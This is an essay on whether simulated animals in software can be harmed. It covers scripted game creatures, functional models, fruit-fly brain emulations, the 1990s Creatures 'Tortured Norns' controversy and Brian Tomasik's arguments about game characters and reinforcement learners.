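# The Moral Status and Protection of Simulated Animals in Interactive Software

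## Simulated animals, moral status and the means of protecting them

A simulated animal is a creature in software that looks or behaves like an animal, whatever produces its behaviour. Simulated animals appear in video games, virtual pets and artificial-life programs, whose makers try to produce lifelike behaviour from simple simulated biology. Many yelp, limp, flee or seem to grieve when a user hurts them. Since the 1990s, philosophers, psychologists, players and game designers have disagreed over whether anyone can wrong such a creature, whether hurting it is wrong for some other reason, and what designers should do about it.

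The disagreement is hard to settle because very different programs can make a simulated animal look and sound the same. If a player kicks a dog in a game and it whimpers and limps away, the player has only the moving picture and the sound to judge by.

### What can lie behind a whimper

The whimper may be a scripted reaction, a response the program plays when some condition holds. The game checks whether the player's boot has touched the dog's body. If it has, the game plays a sound file and a limping animation, and perhaps lowers the number that represents the dog's health, but no internal state resembles pain.

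The dog may instead be a functional model, a simulated animal with internal drives, learning or chemistry that affect its behavior after the kick. The kick might raise a variable that represents fear, the fear might suppress hunger, and a learning rule might link both to the player's approach. The dog would then back away the next time the player approached, before anyone touched it.

The last possibility is a brain emulation, software that reproduces the wiring and activity of a particular animal's nervous system. Engineers would map a real dog's neurons and the connections between them, calculate how signals spread through that network, and feed in the kick as signals from a simulated skin. If the copy were good enough, the network would produce the whimper without anyone writing a rule for it.

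Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction more sharply in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, using "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs and "emulation" for one that matches them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. This is because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and an animal's whimper holds even less than a diary.

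No one can yet build the emulated dog. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, and the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The nearest thing to an emulated animal in a game is a fruit fly. In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and within days programmers had connected it to games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes a version that plays the shooter Doom. When the fly takes damage in the game, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment. The programmer warns that he has no proof that the model learns to survive longer, according to the Russian games site Playground.ru (*Муху-дрозофилу научили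 играть в DOOM*).

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault explains how modellers simulate a fly's brain from a wiring map. The map is a table of numbers, A, in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> counts the connections from neuron j to neuron i. It leaves out how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers guess these, borrow them from the literature or fit them. They usually treat each neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. One influential model of 2024 gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all the connections by a single constant found by trial and error. Mineault adds that most of the game demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and he says outright that the virtual fly brains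 are not conscious. A startup called Eon Systems has claimed a whole fly emulation that drives a virtual body, but it had not released the part that connects brain to body when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

On this evidence, the simulated flies fall somewhere between a functional model and a brain emulation, because they use real fly wiring but much of the rest is guesswork. That is a reason not to treat them as copies of flies. Whether a much better copy would feel anything is a separate question, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey.

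### Sentience and moral status

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Jones (2022), in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, writes that animal ethicists use the word for conscious experiences with an attractive or aversive quality, such as pleasure, pain, anxiety and fear. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, notes that others use it more loosely, some to mean any conscious experience and some to mean only responsiveness to stimuli, with or without consciousness. In that last sense, even a scripted dog that reacts to being kicked would be sentient, but people who ask whether it can suffer want to know whether it feels anything bad.

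*What is sentience?* points out that plants react to harmful stimuli and grow their roots toward water, and that as far as anyone knows, there is nothing it feels like to be a plant. So a response to damage, such as a whimper, is weak evidence of pain on its own, and a whimper that a programmer added as a sound file is no evidence at all.

A functional model is harder to judge. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, explains functionalism, the view that a state is pain because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. If that is right, a program with an internal state that did everything pain does in a dog would be in pain. Elamrani also describes an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined an enormous crowd of people copying the organisation of a brain by radio, each person doing the job of one neuron. Block thought it implausible that the crowd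 as a whole would feel anything. But even a functionalist has little reason to worry about a simple game dog, because a fear variable that suppresses hunger and triggers a retreat does only a small part of what pain does in a living animal.

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for other beings. On the usual view, dogs have moral status and cups do not. For utilitarians, moral status means that the being's pleasure and pain count in the sum that decides which act is best. On other accounts, a person who disregards the being's claims without justification does something wrong and also wrongs the being, as one can wrong a neighbour. Whether a player can wrong a dog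 in a game depends on whether the dog has moral status.

Most authors who grant moral status to real animals ground it in sentience. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the philosopher Jonathan Birch explained why sentience matters by going back to Jeremy Bentham, who thought the question to ask about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. *What is sentience?* argues for this by comparing pain with what is good or bad for a car or a plant. Things can help or hinder a car's working, and a plant needs water and light, but neither contains a subject who minds. Pain is vividly and urgently bad for the one who feels it. The essay concedes that this argument rests on a judgment that nobody can prove, and supports it by considering the alternatives. If moral status required thought or self-awareness, we would have no direct duty to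 spare pain to humans who can feel but fall short of that standard. That is very hard to believe, and if feeling is enough for those humans, it is difficult to say why it should not be enough for a dog.

The view has opponents. Chalmers imagines beings who perceive, think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure or pain, and finds it monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He concludes that moral status may require consciousness but does not require good or bad feelings. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a serious possibility that robust agency, a capacity for planning and choosing, is enough. Some environmental philosophers would include every living thing. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic works on robots, programs and other artefacts and found autonomy, rationality and several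 other proposed criteria, with sentience or consciousness apparently the most frequent. This dispute has little bearing on the kicked dog, because its whimper matters to people as a sign of pain, and Chalmers too accepts that a being capable of pain has moral status.

### Direct and indirect reasons

A direct reason not to harm a simulated animal rests on the animal's own interests. If an emulated dog felt a kick, its pain would be a direct reason not to kick it. An indirect reason concerns the user's character, real animals or other people. The standard example is Kant's objection to cruelty to animals. He reserved moral status for beings capable of rational self-government, which excludes dogs, but he still condemned cruelty to them. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he did so because cruelty may make us prone to mistreat people.

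Kant was talking about real dogs, but his reasoning would also apply to simulated ones if kicking them changed the person who does it. Whether it does is an empirical question. Some virtue ethicists hold that harming animals is incompatible with the character traits we ought to display, whatever the consequences. Extended to games, that view would condemn a player who enjoys a simulated dog's whimper, even if he never hurts anything else.

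The strength of people's feelings about an act is a poor guide to which sort of reason applies. The Encyclopedia warns against inferring moral status from how bad an act is. It may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than a stranger's, yet the two children have the same moral status. Similarly, an outcry over a game about torturing dogs could be wholly justified even if the dogs in it had no moral status.

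A designer may protect a simulated animal without believing that it feels anything. She may expect players to find its whimper distressing, want a gentle mood, or think that a game should not make cruelty fun. The fruit-fly programs also raised concern in someone who doubted that the simulated animal was sentient. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) admitted to "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about them, though he thought the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient and would not want the experiments to stop.

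Other people are unsure whether a simulated animal has interests. Long and colleagues describe two ways to go wrong about a nonhuman being: treating an object as though it had interests, and treating a being with interests as an object. A designer who thinks there is a small chance that her creature suffers may protect it because of that chance. Her reason is still direct, though weaker than if she were certain.

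### From a warning to a ban

Protective measures differ in how much choice they leave the user. Design friction is a feature that leaves a harmful act possible but penalizes it or makes it slower, less rewarding or more unpleasant. A guardrail is a feature or rule that prevents the act or keeps it out of the product. The measures for the kicked dog are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

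| Measure | What it means for the player who wants to kick the dog | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message asks the player to reconsider | Design friction |
| Visible reaction | The dog whimpers, limps or cowers | Design friction |
| Penalty | The player loses money, points or the goodwill of other characters | Design friction |
| Withheld reward | Hurting the dog yields no loot and no progress | Design friction |
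| Invulnerable animal | The boot lands and does nothing | Guardrail |
| Act left out | The game has no way to kick a dog | Guardrail |
| Ban by a store or a law | The shop refuses the game, or the state forbids it | Guardrail |

The order is open to argument, especially in the middle. A withheld reward ranks above a penalty here because a player can decide that a kick is worth the penalty, whereas a kick that earns nothing has no practical purpose. But a player who kicks dogs for fun isn't doing it for the reward, so a heavy penalty might stop him sooner. The visible reaction is the least predictable of the measures, because the dog's whimper stops some players from kicking it again and leads others to repeat the kick just to hear it.

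The effect of a measure also depends on the kind of creature it protects. A programmer can make a scripted dog invulnerable just by stopping its health from falling. In a functional model, the kick would also have to leave the fear variable unchanged, or the dog would still cower from a blow that did not lower its health. If the dog were a brain emulation that could feel, it would make little sense to use its whimper as a deterrent, because the pain behind the whimper is what the measure should prevent. Bans are imposed from outside the studio and apply to a whole product. They stop players whom no warning or fine would deter, but they can also block a game that shows cruelty in order to condemn it.

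Three questions help to clarify any dispute over a simulated animal. What produces the creature's reaction? Do objectors think the act harms the creature, the user, real animals or other people? What protection did somebody adopt or demand, and why? The reason needs a separate answer because one studio may make its dogs invulnerable out of concern for the dogs and another to avoid upsetting its customers, and a player who kicks a dog could not tell the two games apart.

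## Norns: the 1990s dispute over torturing artificial creatures

Creatures, a computer game released in late 1996, let home users keep a functional model as a pet. Its animals, the Norns, are small furry bipeds that hatch from eggs, learn a few words, breed and die. The player appears in their world as a hand. In *Nine hours to live in Eden*, a review of the first sequel, Sharples (1998) explained that clicking a Norn's nose tickles it and clicking its rear slaps it. Sharples, a professor of educational technology, had caught himself talking to the screen while raising his first Norn, and he felt an urgent responsibility for it. The original game sold 600,000 copies in about two years, according to Times Higher Education.

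Its designer, Steve Grand, was a British programmer who had taught himself biology. He explained in Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002) that he had programmed the rules for a nerve cell, a chemical reaction and a gene, built a large network from these parts, and let the behaviour emerge from it.

### What a slap does inside a Norn

Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) set out the design of *Creatures* in a technical paper, which Grand took to a conference the following year. They gave each Norn a brain of about 1,000 simulated neurons in nine groups, or lobes, with roughly 5,000 connections between them. Zucconi, who made a short documentary about the game, counts 952 neurons. The figure for connections is plausible, because the 16 neurons that choose the Norn's action take 256 inputs each, or 4,096 in total. The fruit fly that Google and Janelia mapped has more than 170 times as many neurons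 as a Norn.

Suppose a Norn pushes a toy and the player slaps it. The Norn cries out, and a neuron that stands for "I've been slapped" becomes active. The slap also changes the Norn's chemistry. Each chemical in Creatures is just a label with a number for its concentration, and some of the chemicals stand for drives, such as the drive to avoid pain or to reduce hunger. The higher the concentration, the more pressing the drive. Events act on the drives through two reactions:

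- drive raiser → drive + punishment
- drive reducer + drive → reward

Grand and colleagues describe the slap as a punishment signal. They don't list the chemicals it releases, but pain is the obvious drive for it to raise. If so, the slap releases a pain raiser, which turns into two other chemicals, pain and punishment. The pain makes a neuron in the drive lobe more active, and the punishment changes what the Norn does later.

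The largest lobe holds 640 neurons, each of which comes to stand for a situation. One of them might fire only when the Norn is bored and a toy is within reach. These neurons feed the action neurons, one for pushing, one for running away and so on, through connections that either excite or inhibit. At each step the program works out a new value for every action neuron:

S<sub>new</sub> = S<sub>old</sub> + E − I

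E is the total of the exciting signals, and I is the total of the inhibiting ones. The value also drifts back toward a resting level. The Norn performs the action with the highest value.

Punishment strengthens connections in a Norn's brain that inhibit actions. When a connection carries a signal to the action the Norn is performing, the program marks that connection as susceptible to change, and the mark fades with time. If a Norn is slapped just after pushing something, the marks are still fresh, so the punishment chemical strengthens the inhibiting connections between that situation and pushing. Each connection has a short-term weight, which rises at once and then falls back, and a long-term weight, which rises slowly toward it. Grand and colleagues wanted a single bad experience to deter a Norn strongly at first without teaching it a sweeping lesson.

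Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the value carried over from the previous step, that pushing the toy scores 30 − 5 = 25 before the slap and picking it up scores 20, so the Norn pushes it. The slap raises the inhibition from 5 to 15. Pushing now scores 15, so the Norn picks the toy up instead. The inhibition later settles at 8, which raises the score for pushing to 22, and the Norn pushes the toy again. After several slaps, the inhibition might settle at 11. Pushing would then score only 19, so the Norn would keep picking the toy up.

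The lesson can carry over to toys the Norn has never seen. A new object that shares features with the old one activates some of the same situation neurons, and their connections to pushing are already weaker. The Norn learns this way whether or not the slap is fair, so a player who slapped a Norn whenever it ate would teach it to leave food alone.

### The Tortured Norns site

In 1997, Grand told players on the newsgroup alt.games.creatures that his Norns were "clearly in safe hands". Years later, nornagon reposted the message in *are they alive*. Grand had also foreseen rougher owners. An early description of the game, quoted on Creatures Wiki, includes among its imagined owners a granny who dresses the creature up and a brute who butchers it.

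The dispute began when somebody calling himself NornAbuse told the newsgroup that he loved to beat his Norns for no reason. Another player, AntiNorn, thought the post was a provocation and wondered how people would react to a whole website like it. He meant to keep his site, Tortured Norns, online for a few days, but the response was so large that he kept it going. He told the journalist Mark Frauenfelder, in a 1998 Wired.com interview republished in The Magnet's *The Norn Torturer*, that he was in his late twenties and serving in the US Navy.

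The site's launch, the first threats and the petition against the site probably all date from between late 1997 and the autumn of 1998. AntiNorn said he had been playing for a little over a year, which puts the interview at the end of 1997 or later, and he spoke of Creatures 2 as still to come. Sharples called that game "just released" on 2 October 1998. However, the reprint has a garbled date in December.

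The site showed pictures of abused Norns and offered the creatures for download. The first, Slave, had learned to call the player's hand "God". According to Creatures Wiki, she had a genetic alcohol problem and arrived with so much of one toxin in her blood that her new owner had to inject her with a large dose of glycogen. AntiNorn boasted that Norn lovers had adopted her and unwittingly bred drunken offspring from her. The original site also had a recording of someone slapping her to death. AntiNorn later added more Norns, recipes, and objects that helped other players torture their own.

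AntiNorn began receiving death threats by email almost as soon as he announced the site. Frauenfelder printed one in which the writer promised to chain AntiNorn to a wall, then beat and starve him until he knew how the Norns felt. AntiNorn found most of the hate mail funny but was disturbed that most of the threats came from children aged 12 to 16.

During the same months, a player known as Eagle Woman, who ran a fan site, petitioned to have Tortured Norns removed from a webring, a chain of linked fan sites. She had 60 signatures when Frauenfelder wrote, but the ring's owner had not acted. AntiNorn said he would probably have left the ring if she had asked him. Other players founded a protest group, Equal Rights For Norns, and some tried to get Tortured Norns closed by complaining that it broke its host's rules. Creatures Wiki gives no dates for the group or the complaints. At the time of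 the interview, neither GeoCities, which hosted the site, nor Cyberlife, the company behind the game, had contacted AntiNorn. In an interview Salon published in January 2002, Grand said he thought the site was still running.

Several players responded by downloading the tortured Norns, nursing them back to health and offering them on their own sites. AntiNorn was pleased, because he had wanted to give bored breeders a challenge. He said that some of them had learned genetics to repair his Norns.

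### What the players disagreed about

Many of the protesters thought that Norns were alive and that players therefore owed them protection. According to Fanlore, the newsgroup produced a Rights for Norns Society as well as Equal Rights For Norns. Being alive is a weak reason for protection, since plants are alive too. The protesters needed to show that Norns can suffer, which would not follow even if Norns were alive.

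For years, players kept debating whether Norns are alive. In *Are they alive?*, Boschloo (2005) proposed a test in which people pretend to be Norns. He argued that if observers could not tell them from real Norns, then Norns should count as alive. Another player replied that a person can also pretend to be a rock. The same objection applies to a test of this kind for suffering, since a person can imitate something that feels nothing.

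AntiNorn thought the protesters had forgotten that this was a game. He described most of the supposedly loving players as "vindictive, hateful people who lack a firm grip on reality". Both sides could quote the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had called Norns "quasi-conscious little pets" but said in 1998 that they were "more a cunning illusion than living beings", as Zucconi reports. AntiNorn's complaint is easy to sympathise with, because believing that Norns suffer would not justify threatening his life. But the protesters' bad behaviour is not evidence about what Norns feel.

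In her petition, Eagle Woman objected that children could reach the site through the ring, and that what they found there amounted to "emotional child abuse". This reason was indirect, since it did not depend on what a Norn feels, and it called for a smaller remedy than closing the site. A minority on the newsgroup had a similar concern, and also feared that torturing Norns might lead to violence against real animals. They accepted that adults could play as they liked, but worried that website filters might let the torture pages through because the pages were about a game. If AntiNorn was right about the ages of the people who threatened him, the site upset children badly, though that is different from making them cruel.

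AntiNorn defended himself with the last position, that users may play as they wish. He said that 95 per cent of Creatures sites were cute, that players had exhausted the nurturing side of the game and that the community needed livening up. He also enjoyed being the villain. If Norns feel nothing, his argument is a good defence of what he did on his own computer. It is a little weaker for the Norns he gave away, because people who took in Slave to help her could unintentionally breed sick Norns.

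### Steve Grand's view

Grand came to call Norns alive, but he denied that they were conscious. In the 1996 paper he and his co-authors declined to claim that the creatures were alive. A year later he told the newsgroup that he had meant them to be living things "or as near to it as I could get", and asked the players to vote on it. By 2000 he had told *New Scientist* that he was "happy to call them alive" because they reproduce and have a metabolism (the interview appears on Stanford University's *Creatures* page). In the Salon interview he defined life more broadly, as any system that keeps itself going by adapting, but admitted that this technical sense of the word missed most of the richness of being alive.

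*Seduced by the simulated life*, a sceptical review of Grand's book *Creation* in Times Higher Education, objects that a simulated railway is not a railway, so simulated life need not be real life. Whether the comparison works depends on what the computer is simulating. A simulated train carries no passengers, but a computer that plays chess really is playing chess. A Norn's learning is like the chess, because the Norn really does behave differently after a slap. Its digestion is like the train, because there is no food to digest. A functionalist would say pain is like the chess and an opponent would say it is like the train, so the railway comparison doesn't settle their disagreement.

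Grand told Salon that Norns were "certainly not conscious" because they had no imagination. They react to what is in front of them, but they cannot think ahead, model the world in their heads or imagine being someone else. He explained the theory behind this in *Steve Grand*, an interview with Nason (2007). By the time the brain has processed an event, the event is over, so the brain runs a simulation that keeps slightly ahead of the world. Grand believed that this simulation, which Norns lack, is what we are conscious of.

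This does not justify the word "certainly". Grand told Nason that nobody yet had a clue what consciousness is. Imagination is also a demanding test for pain. A Norn that cannot think ahead might still feel pain when slapped, even though it cannot dread the next slap.

Grand told Salon that he had never been able to decide whether something was wrong with AntiNorn or whether the man had a point to make, and that he suspected him of joking. He did not say whether AntiNorn had done wrong. The threats baffled him because the senders seemed to value his creatures above a human life. But he was glad that Norns made people ask whether it is all right to be cruel to such things. He thought that if machines ever had feelings, we would have to give them the same rights as other living things.

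### Whether a slapped Norn suffers

If the Norn's pain variable were actual pain, the protesters would have had a direct reason to object to the torture. The variable does more than a scripted reaction does, and the table compares both with a real dog.

| After a blow | Game dog with a scripted reaction | Norn | Real dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes inside | At most, a health number | Pain and punishment chemicals, which affect the choice of action | A brain and body in pain |
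| What it learns to avoid | Nothing | Whatever it was doing at the time | What it was doing, and often the person too |
| Learned fear | None | Apparently none | Fear at the sight of the boot |
| Thinking ahead | None | None | Probably some |
| How it senses the world | A check for contact | One neuron for each kind of object or event | Millions of sensory cells |

On screen a Norn seems to look around, which makes the last row easy to overlook. Grand admitted to Nason that he had cheated. A Norn that "sees" a carrot gets one signal on its "food" neuron. A slap reaches it in much the same way, without any skin, wound or body part that hurts.

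The claim about learned fear comes from a player's essay, Abnormal Diversity's *My Thoughts On Norn Torture*. The essayist holds that Norns lack classical conditioning, although reward and punishment change their actions. Through classical conditioning, a dog comes to salivate at a bell rung before every meal, and an animal can come to fear a place where somebody hurt it. The technical paper by Grand and colleagues supports the essayist's claim. Punishment alters the connections that lead to actions, but they describe no way for the sight of the hand to start raising the fear chemical. So a Norn might learn to run from the hand without being afraid of it.

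The essayist concludes that torturing Norns is acceptable because most of the harm in torture comes from the trauma afterwards, and a Norn cannot be traumatised. The essay accepts that Norns are alive and that they suffer while the torture lasts. But if a Norn really suffers for an hour, that hour is bad for it even if it is calm the next day. We would not excuse someone who tortured a dog and then gave it a drug to erase the memory. If the essay is right about conditioning, the harm is much smaller, but whether there is any harm depends on whether the Norn feels the slap.

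The best case for saying that a Norn feels pain comes from functionalism. The pain variable rises when something hits the Norn, makes some actions less likely, and causes the Norn to learn to avoid another blow. It also competes with other needs. A hungry Norn may go back to food it was slapped for eating, if the connections from hunger excite eating more than the slap inhibits it, and a hungry dog might do the same. Grand pointed out that our own emotions involve chemicals too, though he did not think love was only a chemical.

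But very little of this is specific to pain. Every drive in a Norn, including boredom, produces punishment when it rises and reward when it falls, and Grand and colleagues write that the chemicals have no inherent properties. The boredom variable differs from the pain variable in what raises it and which neuron it feeds. If the programmers had swapped the two names, the Norn would have behaved exactly as before. A functionalist can rightly answer that names do not matter in a brain either, but then the claim depends entirely on what the variable does. It lowers the score of some recent action, which also happens in a program that learns noughts and crosses by losing points.

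The essayist Brian Tomasik treats sentience as a matter of degree and accepts that such a program suffers very slightly. The more natural conclusion is that the Norn's pain variable, like the simple game dog's fear variable, does too little of what pain does, so the strongest claim made for the Norns probably fails. But nobody can rule out that the slap hurts, because there is no agreed theory of what else pain requires.

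The players' feelings are weak evidence for the claim, because Grand told Salon that he had deliberately made it easy for people to treat his creatures as persons. His mother cried when the program crashed during a courtship between two Norns. The developers themselves saw Norns cooperate over a ball and chase each other in what looked like unrequited love, and they wrote that it was very difficult to say how much of this was genuine and how much the observer had read into it.

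### The slap in later games

Creatures 2 still had the slap in October 1998, after the dispute, and players commenting on a history of the series by the Reddit user SplurgyA remember hitting creatures in every main game. In Creatures 3 and its companion, Docking Station, a Norn could also learn to like or dislike particular individuals, according to Abnormal Diversity. One Reddit commenter had beaten a Grendel, a member of the aggressive species that preys on Norns, and reported that it kept repeating "grendl dislike god". A fan had earlier bred a kind of Grendel that ran away when the player spanked it.

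The only report of a milder punishment concerns two simpler games for young children. It comes from another commenter, who was unsure but thought that players could not hit their Norns in these games and sprayed them with water instead.

The developers could probably have removed the slap from the main games without much loss. Norns learn from the consequences of what they do, and Zucconi describes 19 built-in instincts that supply rewards and punishments while a Norn sleeps. Grand's team added these because players would not want to correct a pet after every action. But removing the slap would hardly have stopped AntiNorn, who also starved his Norns, handed them over to Grendels and bred a drink problem into Slave. To prevent all of that, the developers would have had to remove hunger, predators and the freedom to alter genes, which were much of what made Creatures worth playing.

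## Whether a simulated animal can itself be harmed

Most of the players who defended the Norns assumed that a creature made of software could suffer. Tomasik argues for this view in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* and applies the argument to game characters far simpler than a Norn. When a friend suggested in 2009 that small agent-like programs might matter morally, he thought the idea was crazy. By early 2014 he had changed his mind, and an interview with the news site Vox brought his view wide attention that year.

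He thinks that present-day game characters matter a tiny amount for their own sakes, perhaps about as much as plants, and that a few very elaborate ones may come close to the simplest insects. If he is right, a player who kicks a simulated dog has a direct but extremely weak reason to stop.

### From animals to game characters

Tomasik begins by comparing what animals and game characters are made of. Both are arrangements of physical parts. A dog's neurons only pass on signals, and a game character depends on transistors, which form the logic gates that run the game's code. At a low enough level, both consist of mindless operations, which undercuts the argument people sometimes make that a character can't matter because it consists only of such operations.

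Tomasik then considers what these operations do together. Many game characters check variables describing their own condition, pass the results to other parts of the program, and choose among possible actions to reach a goal. He sees these as very faint forms of self-awareness, brain-wide information sharing, and planning. Many characters also have a measure of how they are doing, usually hit points, which fall with each injury and bring death at zero. Some characters act to keep their hit points up. His example from the strategy game *Revenge of the Titans* is less convincing. Enemy drones choose which building to attack using a formula that includes damage, but the formula compares the damage with the building's hit points, so it does not measure how the drone itself is doing.

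The last step is that sentience has no sharp lower limit. If a dog's sentience consists of many such abilities in elaborate form, a character with a few of them in crude form has a trace of sentience. Tomasik compares human sentience to a boulder and a game character's to a grain of sand. Anyone who cares a lot about animals should therefore care a tiny bit about the more elaborate characters.

The claim about parts is sound, but it shows only that being made of simple parts does not rule out feeling in a program. The last step is much easier to resist, because two things can differ by degree in many respects and still differ completely in one. A wheelbarrow has a wheel and carries loads, as a lorry does, but it has no engine. If sentience is like the engine, a game dog can share several features with a real dog and have no sentience.

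Tomasik's best answer, in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), is an argument from evolution. If sentience switched on all at once, at some point two wholly unconscious parents had a child who grew up conscious with a brain almost the same as theirs. That is hard to believe, and he adds that neuroscience has found no species at which brains suddenly begin to work differently. This is a good reason to think sentience evolved gradually in animals. It gives less support to the claim about games, because a gradual process can still start from nothing, and a game character may have none of whatever the first faintly sentient animals had.

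Tomasik also has an unusual view of sentience. He considers it a description we apply to physical processes, more readily to some than to others, rather than a hidden quantity that scientists could one day measure. On this view, how sentient a game dog is depends partly on how much we decide to care about it. The philosopher Steve Torrance rejected this sort of view as absurd. He wrote that his own consciousness is a fact known to him, and that anyone who denied it would be mistaken, whatever their moral attitude toward him. Most people would say the same about a dog in pain. A reader who agrees with Torrance can accept everything Tomasik writes about hit points and planning and still ask whether the character feels anything.

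### Goombas and characters that defend themselves

Even on Tomasik's view, some game characters barely matter morally. A Goomba, the small brown enemy in *Super Mario Bros.*, walks in one direction until it hits an obstacle and then turns round. It does not look for Mario or try to avoid being jumped on. Tomasik points out that a bouncing ball is arguably more complicated, because it also speeds up, slows down and loses energy to friction.

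Unlike a Goomba, a creature in *Pokémon* may give up a chance to attack and use its turn on a move that only reduces the damage it takes later. Other games use planning software to choose a character's actions. Jeff Orkin, who developed the system for the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, explained it with the example of a rat that has two goals, to kill its enemy and to patrol. The program searches the rat's possible actions for a sequence that would achieve the more important goal. Because the rat cannot attack, the search fails, and the rat goes back to patrolling.

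Tomasik describes the contrast using two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the physical stance toward something when we predict its behaviour from physical facts such as its position and speed. We take the intentional stance when we predict its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The physical stance is enough for a Goomba, but for the rat it is easier to say that it wants to attack, has no way to, and so patrols instead.

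He tentatively suggests a test for when the intentional stance is justified. Write L for the length of the shortest description of something. The stance earns its place if

L(model) + L(behaviour, given the model) < L(behaviour on its own)

His example is a moose walking to a river to drink. Listing every step of its path takes a long description, but a few words saying that it is thirsty and knows where the river is rule out most of the paths it might have followed, leaving only small deviations to describe. A Goomba's path is so simple that mentioning its wishes would lengthen the description.

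The test measures how useful it is to describe a system as having goals. Tomasik admits that search engines and the programs that share out work among computers also pass it, and he is willing to extend a minuscule concern to them. The philosopher John Searle treated this kind of result as a refutation. If anything that behaves regularly has goals, he argued, then a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Tomasik accepts the conclusion Searle thought absurd and says that stones and brains differ only by degrees. But a trace of goals that is found almost everywhere is a weak reason to protect the simulated dog, because it gives the player a similar reason to spare the program that draws the wallpaper. Any stronger reason to spare the dog depends on how much larger its trace is.

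The *Pokémon* creature also shows that describing behaviour in terms of goals can mislead. It may defend itself because the program searched through possible futures, or because a single line of code raises its defences whenever its health drops below a third, and the two can look identical on screen.

### Fiction, acting and what the program does

Tomasik distinguishes game characters from characters in films and plays, in response to the objection that a simulated dog is fictional. Nobody rushes to help a character who is stabbed in a film, and children learn the difference between stories and reality at about the age of three to five. Tomasik argues that films and plays don't harm anyone because they deceive us. The sword that seems to enter an actor's chest slides under his arm, and he is not in agony. A game character really does lose hit points, recoil and stop working, and there is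 no actor behind it who is only pretending.

He accepts that games contain a lot of acting. A scripted dog's yelp is acting, although the dog really does lose hit points.

Tomasik uses the same distinction to explain why a recording of a game matters less than the game. The pixels in a recording are fixed, whereas the character in the game would not have recoiled if the player had missed, and would have recoiled differently if hit somewhere else. He thinks this dependence on what happens is part of what makes an agent matter.

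These arguments show that something real happens to the dog, but not yet that it is bad for the dog. A warehouse's stock count really does fall because somebody buys a chair, yet nobody inside the record is worse off. If a fall in the dog's health count is different, the difference must lie in how it affects the dog, and it has very little effect on a scripted dog until the count reaches zero.

### Learning from rewards and punishments

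Tomasik's case is stronger for programs that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numbers as rewards or punishments, and changes its behaviour to collect a higher total. In a 2014 paper, Tomasik argues that sentience comes in degrees and that reinforcement learning resembles learning in animal brains. He also argues that it bears on an agent's welfare, because rewards define success or failure for the agent. He concludes that present-day reinforcement learners deserve a very small amount of moral consideration.

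The resemblance to brains is closest in a method called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After each step it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the situation it moved to, r is the reward it received during the move, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

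A simulated dog's program might predict a future reward of 0.5 when the dog stands next to the player, who has fed it there before. This time the player kicks the dog, which gives a reward of −1, and it ends up by a wall, where the predicted reward is 0.2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the prediction error is −1 + (0.9 × 0.2) − 0.5 = −1.32. If the program adjusts its prediction by a tenth of the error each time, the prediction for standing next to the player falls from 0.5 to about 0.37. A few more kicks would make it negative, and the dog would learn to stay away.

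Neuroscientists have found that brief bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave much like δ. For instance, once an animal has learned that a sound comes before food, the burst comes with the sound rather than the food. Tomasik cites this as evidence of a real likeness between programs and brains, but he also notes that the pleasure seems to come from eating the food, so the dopamine signal is not itself the pleasure. A program that accurately copies how animals learn may therefore leave out how they feel.

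Tomasik also raises a deeper difficulty, which is that nothing in such a program marks a number as painful. Suppose the kicked dog lives for exactly 100 steps and gets a reward of −1 for each step with a kick and 0 for any other. If we then add 2 to every reward, a step with a kick gives 1 and any other step gives 2. The total reward of every possible life rises by 200, so the ranking of lives stays the same and the dog avoids kicks exactly as it did before. It would be strange if this change had turned its misery into mild pleasure. Tomasik considers several ways of telling pleasure from pain, such as whether the agent seeks or avoids an experience, and finds none that works cleanly for simple programs. He takes this uncertainty as a reason for caution, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the −1 was ever pain.

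The method has been used in work on games. McPartland and Gallagher trained a character for a shooter by giving it a reward of −1.0 when it was killed and −0.000002 when it was wounded. Developers can finish such training before they release a game, so that the character learns nothing while people play. Tomasik recommends this as more humane because it reduces the amount of learning. For games like *Creatures*, where creatures learn from the player's punishments, he suggests that a creature could faint before it had endured too much.

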